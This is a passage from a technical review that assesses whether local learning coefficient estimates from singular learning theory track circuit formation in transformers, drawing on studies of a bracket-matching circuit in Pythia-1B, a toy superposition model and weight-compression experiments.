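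Ablating individual heads led to a more specific hypothesis. One second-layer head specialised in closing brackets, and at the end of training, ablating a certain first-layer head damaged many of the same predictions. At step 8,500, however, that first-layer head had been responsible for a different set of multigrams.

They used path patching, a form of ablation that changes the information travelling along one route through a network, to test whether the bracket head depended on the first layer. They replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with their averages, but only in the input to the bracket head. If the bracket head did not rely on them, this would make little difference.

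The result depended on the kind of bracket. Patching raised the loss on a closing parenthesis that came after a closing quotation mark nested inside the parentheses, and this effect appeared at about the time the estimates had suggested. When nothing was nested inside the parentheses, patching caused some damage during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training. The bracket head had apparently come to rely on the first layer for nested brackets but not for simple ones.

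The weights changed in a consistent way. During LM4, the second-layer multigram heads began to read more from the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads, as measured by the alignment of their weight matrices. The alignment between the first-layer multigram heads and the induction heads began to decline over the same period.

This evidence is stronger than a match between two curves because the estimates suggested a change in particular heads at a particular time, and interventions at several checkpoints tested for that change. But the refined estimates did not identify the circuit by themselves. Wang and colleagues chose the one-layer model as a source of text because they already suspected that layers were working together, and they needed ablations to find out what the heads were doing.

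The multigram heads also continued to reorganise during stage LM5, where Hoogland and colleagues had found nothing significant. Parts of a network can therefore change while the curve for the whole network stays nearly flat, as Murfet expected for larger models. Wang and colleagues drew their conclusions from a network with only 16 heads, few enough to examine individually.

### Twenty runs of a toy model

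In a 2026 post on an online forum, a researcher tried to break the link between the LLC and circuit formation using the toy model of superposition, the small network in which Chen and colleagues had compared SGD with the Bayesian posterior. The work has not been peer reviewed.

The event of interest was a jump in effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the weight matrix uses. In a clean run, it stayed near 1.81 for a while and then rose suddenly to 2.00. But of 20 runs that were identical except for their random seeds, only about a quarter had a clear plateau followed by a jump, and about a fifth became permanently stuck at a poor solution.

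With 20 runs, the true proportion of clean jumps could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. Even so, a researcher who trained this network once and published a clean curve could easily mislead readers about how it usually develops. The transformers that Hoogland and colleagues trained were much more consistent across seeds, so the toy model's variability may not carry over to them.

When a clean jump did occur, the estimated LLC was consistently higher at that moment than at randomly chosen moments in the same run. This is a useful control, and its result favours the proponents. However, the individual features had emerged much earlier, at around step 700, and the measurable effect on the estimate came with the later jump in rank. The estimate therefore gave little sign of the features emerging, which most people would call new structure.

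The forum post's strongest claim comes from varying the sparsity of the data, the proportion of input features that are zero. At a sparsity of 0.7, the network can store more features than it has dimensions. At 0.3, it stores only two, one for each dimension, and does not transition to superposition. Yet the estimated LLC drifted about three times as much during training at 0.3 as at 0.7. The researcher concluded that this falsifies the claim that drift in the LLC tracks circuit formation.

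That conclusion is too strong. The runs at 0.3 lack one particular transition, but the network still learns to represent two features, which is also a change in structure. A large drift in the estimate during these runs therefore doesn't show that the estimate moves when the network's structure stays the same.

The two settings also produce different losses. Each feature is active 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7. An error in how the network represents a feature affects the loss only when that feature is active, so the same error produces about 2.3 times as much curvature at 0.3. When the sampler's Gaussian pull outweighs the curvature, the estimate grows in proportion to the curvature. In that case, most of the threefold difference could come from the data, even if the networks had developed in the same way.

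The experiment is evidence against using the total drift in an estimate to measure how much structure has formed, especially when comparing networks trained on different data. A fairer test of whether the estimate responds to new features would stay within one setting, record when each feature forms in every run, including the untidy ones, and check whether the estimate changes faster at those times than at others.

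## A test against a known circuit in Pythia-1B

In the small transformers, researchers drew the stage boundaries first and then looked for mechanisms to match them. A stricter test starts from a mechanism identified without using the geometry. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a preprint by Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun, reports such a test in Pythia-1B. They used interventions to work out how the model matches brackets. Then they measured the local geometry of all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) at all 154 released checkpoints and compared it with the effects of ablation.

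### The bracket circuit

The model reads strings of nested brackets. When the next bracket is a closing one, the model has to predict the type that matches the most recent unmatched opening bracket. A simple algorithm does this with a stack, a list of the brackets still open. An opening bracket adds its type to the top of the list, a closing bracket removes the top entry, and the top entry determines which closing bracket can come next. Researchers therefore know the correct value of every intermediate variable at every position, which they almost never do for ordinary text.

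Pythia-1B learned this task only partly. At the end of training, on the version with four types of bracket, its top prediction is the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of scored positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time.

To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues ablated each component in turn. They also restored components to an ablated model one at a time until it recovered 80% of the original model's preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one. They then used attention patterns, probes and path patching to help assign roles to 26 components. Nine components in the first layer encode the current token, and eight in the next five layers update the stack. Five attention heads read the required type of bracket, one MLP converts it into a closing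 bracket, and three more MLPs shape the final prediction.

They tested this account on new strings. They used one group to estimate a 24-dimensional space of internal activity that encodes the stack, then removed that space from the outputs of the eight components that update the stack. On 384 other strings, this lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random 24-dimensional spaces left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. Accuracy fell to 39.3% when they removed a three-dimensional space, which encodes the answer, from the 15 components that write to it.

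This is strong evidence that the trained model uses a stack variable, but the account is incomplete. When Ji and colleagues kept only the parts of the components' outputs that encode their named variables, the model retained 76% of its preference for the correct bracket. The components' roles also changed during training. On strings with two types of bracket, ablating one attention head weakened the preference at step 1,000 and strengthened it at step 3,000. The comparison with geometry uses the same 26 components at every checkpoint, so the list probably describes the end of training better than the beginning.

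### Why the rank fixes the LLC

Ablation and degeneracy both depend on how the model's predictions respond to changes in a component. Let u be a change to the component's weights, and let G(u) list the resulting changes in the log-odds of every token at every scored position. The rank of this response map counts the independent effects that small changes to the weights can have. If it has the same value ρ everywhere near the checkpoint, then, as mentioned earlier,

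λ = ρ/2.

Ji and colleagues' proof uses the fact that the KL loss and |G(u)|² have the same LLC. If the rank ρ is constant, a smooth change of coordinates turns G into a map that keeps ρ of the coordinates and drops the rest. The loss then behaves like a sum of ρ squares, and the volume of parameters with loss below ε shrinks as ε^(ρ/2). For example, if two weights a and b affect the output only through their sum, the loss is proportional to (a + b)², the rank is 1 and the LLC is 1/2.

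At the checkpoint, G has the same rank as the Fisher information matrix. So when the rank is constant, the LLC is half the number of directions with nonzero curvature, and we can find it without algebraic geometry. *Dead Directions* (2026) similarly reserves singular learning theory for the directions in which the Fisher information vanishes.

The constant-rank condition can fail for a refined estimate even when it holds for the whole model. Suppose the response is b + a². Its rank is 1 everywhere, and the LLC for both weights is 1/2. If we freeze b at zero and vary only a, the response becomes a², whose rank is 0 at a = 0 and 1 everywhere else. The loss is proportional to a⁴ and the LLC is 1/4, although calculating it from the rank at the checkpoint would give 0.

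The theorem also doesn't imply that ablating components with larger LLCs has a larger effect. In the earlier model with output s·θ, the LLC stayed at 1/2 while the effect of ablation could be any size. Whether the two are correlated in a trained network has to be measured.

### Four measurements of geometry

For these measurements, Ji and colleagues kept their perturbations inside the region described earlier, where the model's predictions hardly change. For each component they measured four properties of the KL loss:

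- The Fisher trace, half the sum of the curvatures, is proportional to the average rise in loss when all the component's weights receive a small random change.
- The gain Fisher is the curvature in a single direction, the one that scales the component's whole output up or down.
- The count is the part of the LLC estimate that comes from curvature, calculated at nβ/γ = 10⁶. Each direction with curvature well above one in a million adds about one half. Ji and colleagues call it the "large-temperature" count, but it is the inverse temperature that is large.
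- The quartic coefficient measures how much faster or slower than a parabola the loss rises as the changes to the weights get larger.

Two components can have the same trace but very different counts. A component with two directions of curvature 1 and a component with 200 directions of curvature 0.01 both have a trace of 2, but their counts, at one half per direction, are about 1 and 100. If the first component's curvatures grow tenfold, its trace grows tenfold but its count stays at about 1.

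### Agreement with ablation at the end of training

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues ranked the 144 components by estimated LLC and by how much ablating each one changed the model's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.64 overall, 0.51 among the attention heads, and 0.80 among the MLPs, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Proponents would expect such a correlation, and it is good evidence that local geometry contains information about which components matter.

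But ordinary curvature explains this result. Ranking the components by Fisher trace gave almost the same order as ranking them by estimated LLC (correlation 0.997). The sampling used nβ/γ = 10, a setting where most of a component's curvature lies in directions below the estimator's threshold, so the estimate is nearly proportional to the trace. Researchers have long used the Fisher information to judge how important parameters are, so a skeptic could accept the result without accepting any of singular learning theory.

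Some of the correlation is also built into the comparison, because both measurements rise when later layers rely more heavily on a component.

### Changes during training

To test whether geometry and mechanism change at the same time during training, Ji and colleagues compared each measurement's changes between neighbouring checkpoints with the changes in the component's ablation effect. They first controlled for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. For the last three measurements in the table, they also controlled for the Fisher trace. The first three columns of numbers give the median rank correlation with the component's own ablation effect. The last column uses the median effect across all components instead.

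| Measurement | All 144 components | 26 in the circuit | 118 others | All 144, against the median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Quartic coefficient | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.09 | not given |

The correlation for the Fisher trace was positive for 97% of the components, and a repeat on new strings gave a similar value for the 33 components it covered. But a component's trace correlated almost as well with the median ablation effect as with the component's own. The traces of different components were also highly correlated with each other, with a median of 0.91 between pairs. Pairing a trace with the ablation effect of a randomly chosen other component lowered the correlation to 0.26, so some of the relationship is specific to the component. Even so, a change in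 one component's trace mostly indicates that ablation effects are changing across the model. It is weak evidence about where they are changing, as one would expect if most of the change in a trace comes from weights outside that component.

The near-perfect result for the gain Fisher provides little evidence about degeneracy. It shows mainly that small ablations predict large ones, since scaling an output by a factor slightly below 1 is a small ablation and scaling it by 0 is a full one. The gain Fisher is useful because it lets researchers measure a component's importance without choosing a replacement for its output, but it is effectively an intervention. Once Ji and colleagues accounted for the gain Fisher, the trace's correlation with ablation fell to 0.07.

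The count is the closest of the four to an LLC, and unlike the trace it is specific to its component. It tracked changes in ablation effects fairly well outside the circuit but hardly at all inside it. The same difference appeared among attention heads alone (0.48 outside and 0.10 inside) and among MLPs alone (0.26 and 0.08), so it isn't due to the mixture of component types. Ji and colleagues attribute it to circuit components growing more important along directions that are already constrained, so that their curvatures rise while the count stays the same, as in the example with two directions.

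This is awkward for proponents, because the circuit is where they would most want the count to work. They could reply that an LLC should detect a mechanism forming rather than an existing one growing stronger. Ji and colleagues also have some evidence on this from their probe for the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, a variable the network has to learn. Changes in the probe's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with changes in any of the four measurements or in the standard SGLD estimate (0.02).

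But that test had little chance of succeeding. On strings with four types of bracket, the probe's R² rose from 0.23 before training to 0.64 at step 2,000 and ended at 0.59. Only 13 of the 154 checkpoints come from the period when the variable was forming, so most of the later changes in the probe's accuracy may be noise. A better test of formation would need many more checkpoints from the first 2,000 steps.

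### A count that never levels off

If a component had 1,000 strongly curved directions and no curvature in the rest, the count would level off at 500 once nβ/γ was large enough, and 500 would be the LLC if the rank were constant. To look for such a plateau, Ji and colleagues estimated the distribution of curvatures, or Fisher spectrum, for every component at every checkpoint. The Fisher matrix for a single attention head has about 2.1 million rows, so they used a method that needs only the matrix's products with vectors.

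The measurements showed no gap and no plateau. Near the end of training, a typical attention head has a Fisher trace of about 0.05. Combined with the median results, this trace gives a count of roughly 140 at nβ/γ = 10⁴, 540 at 10⁵ and 2,150 at 10⁶. The count then grows faster, by factors of 6.7 and 8.4 over the next two tenfold increases in nβ/γ, because the many directions with tiny curvature begin to contribute. If every direction in the head had some curvature, the count would eventually level off at about a million, the value for a regular model of that size.

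This is the best large-model evidence so far for Vaintrob's thermodynamic view, especially his claim that estimates don't level off in practice. Random error in the calculation is only about 1%, but we can't treat any one of these counts as the LLC.

The LLC is defined in the limit, so a missing plateau in this range doesn't contradict the theorem. Chen and Murfet's idea of temperature as resolution also fits a count that keeps growing. But given these spectra, we can't expect a practical estimate from this model to be close to a single exponent. The spectra come from bracket strings and from one component at a time, so the spectrum of the full training loss could look different.

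### Whether anything beyond curvature was needed

Inside the region where predictions are preserved, the quartic correction was small, typically 0.03% of the estimate at nβ/γ = 10⁴. To that accuracy, the estimate depends only on the Fisher spectrum, through a formula David MacKay used in 1992 to measure how many parameters the data determine well.

The results were different when Ji and colleagues sampled with larger perturbations, about 40% of the weights' typical size. At step 2,000, the estimate for the third layer's MLP was 44% higher than its curvature alone would give. The estimate for the first layer's MLP was 13% below its curvature-only value before training, 34% above it at step 2,000, and 3% above it at the end. Many of these samples had left the region where the model's predictions are preserved, so they describe a damaged version of the model.

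The quartic coefficient may explain what standard sampling chains measure when they move far from the checkpoint. Across checkpoints, it correlated at 0.50 with the standard SGLD estimate for the same component, whereas the Fisher trace had almost no correlation with that estimate. But the quartic coefficient's correlation with the component's ablation effect was slightly negative (−0.24). An SGLD estimate can therefore contain real information beyond curvature that isn't about the component's causal role.

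Measuring pairs of components did add some information beyond curvature. Two components can interact, so that changing one alters how the network responds to changes in the other. Ji and colleagues measured this interaction locally for 43 pairs in the circuit. They then ablated both components in each pair and compared the interaction with the part of the resulting effect that the components' individual effects and curvatures did not predict. The median correlation across training was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new batches of strings, and about 0.05 for matched control pairs.

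That result is small but repeatable, and it doesn't depend on an LLC. In a model that Ji and colleagues construct to illustrate it, two components have output scales a and b, and the loss is

log cosh a + log cosh b + log cosh(κab).

The constant κ sets how strongly the components interact. The LLC is 1 for every κ, and the Fisher matrix is also the same for every κ, so neither can be used to detect the interaction. The local geometry can contain information about how parts of a circuit work together that the LLC does not capture.

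### Heads that cover for one another

The eight attention heads in the first layer are partly redundant. At step 32,000, the model favored the correct bracket by a logit difference of 3.55. Ablating all eight heads together lowered this difference by 2.80, but the effects of ablating them one at a time added up to only 0.08.

Adding up the heads' geometry did not reveal this. When effects were measured by the difference in logits, changes in the sum of the eight Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.03 with changes in the joint effect and 0.22 with changes in the summed single-head ablation effects. The uncertainty ranges of these two figures overlap. The correlation with the summed single-head effects was 0.71 when those effects were measured by KL divergence, but that figure is not quite comparable with the 0.03 for the joint effect, which uses logits. The safer conclusion is that the summed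 traces had no detectable correlation with the joint effect.

In principle, geometry can reveal redundancy if one perturbs the components together. For example, a model with output a + b − ab and both weights at 1 still outputs 1 if either weight is set to zero, but outputs 0 if both are. For small changes u and v to the two weights, the output changes by −uv, so the loss is proportional to u²v². Each weight alone has an LLC of zero, while the pair has an LLC of 1/2. The curvature at this point is zero in every direction, so singular learning theory captures a redundancy here that single ablations and the Fisher information both miss.

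Pythia's first-layer heads behaved differently from this example. When Ji and colleagues perturbed all eight together at the end of training, the joint estimate was 3.90, which is 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates. Ordinary curvature predicts such a shortfall when weights in different heads affect the predictions in overlapping ways. Even when the heads were measured jointly, the estimate rose from 1.80 at step 32,000 to 3.90 at the end of training, while the effect of ablating all eight fell from 2.80 to 1.56.

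### Ordinary text and other limits

When Ji and colleagues repeated the final-checkpoint comparison on brackets in natural contexts, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16. Among attention heads it was slightly negative. Replacing 1% of each component's output instead of all of it raised the overall correlation only to 0.19, so the size of the ablations doesn't explain the drop.

The circuit had not been identified on natural text, but the model seems to use some of it there. Removing the stack variable lowered accuracy on brackets in natural text from 83.6% to 58.2%. The natural-text sample had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings.

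Giving every weight the same absolute spread, instead of a spread relative to its typical size, raised the correlation to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural ones. This makes the low figure for natural strings less discouraging for proponents, but the agreement depends on a choice of units for which singular learning theory gives no rule.

These results all come from one training run of one model, and the detailed ones come from one synthetic task that the model never mastered. Results from a single run are correlational, so they cannot distinguish a link between geometry and mechanism from a trend that affects both. Retraining on different data can help make that distinction. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer with 15 million parameters on grids in which a connected path of occupied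 sites runs from bottom to top. Susceptibilities suggested that the network would learn about such paths more easily from sparser grids, and networks retrained on data weighted towards sparse grids did learn to produce the paths faster. A comparable test in Pythia would use geometry to choose training data and then check with interventions whether the bracket circuit formed earlier.

### Compressing larger Pythia models

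LLC estimates for whole models have separate support from compression experiments. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested whether Pythia models with higher estimated LLCs are harder to compress. They rounded every weight to a grid of evenly spaced values and found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. In models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of grid intervals needed rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC over a wide range of checkpoints (R² of about 0.98).

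The volume law gives a reason to expect a relation. Rounding is safe if a cell of the grid fits inside the low-loss region, and the volume of that region shrinks as ε^λ. For a model with d weights, this suggests that each weight needs about

(λ/d)·log₂(1/ε)

bits. Urdshals and colleagues also prove that a model can be used to encode data drawn from a distribution it can represent at an extra cost of λ·log n, to leading order. This is the same penalty that appears in the free energy formula.

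The experiment is too far from the limit to test that formula. At ε = 0.5 the logarithm equals 1, so the formula gives at most half a bit per weight, but a grid with only two values requires one bit per weight. In the formula, the number of bits is also linear in λ, whereas the reported fit is linear in the number of intervals, which grows exponentially with the number of bits. Both relations would look like straight lines over a narrow range of grids.

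Urdshals and colleagues call compressibility an independent check on LLC estimates in models whose true LLC is unknown. The check is useful because a sampler that returned mostly noise would not produce such regular curves. However, the two measurements are fairly similar, since both involve perturbing the weights and measuring the loss, with rounding as the perturbation in the compressibility test. Both also rise during training over the fitted range, so part of the relation could be a shared trend, as it was for the Fisher traces in Pythia-1B.

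The experiment did not test for mechanisms, so it supports step 3 of the proponents' argument more than step 4. Even its support for step 3 concerns only a measure of how precisely the weights must be set. Urdshals and colleagues argue that degeneracy, not the curvature given by the Hessian, makes the leading contribution to compressibility. The theorem implies this as ε goes to zero, but either degeneracy or curvature could explain a straight line at a tolerance of 0.5 nats.
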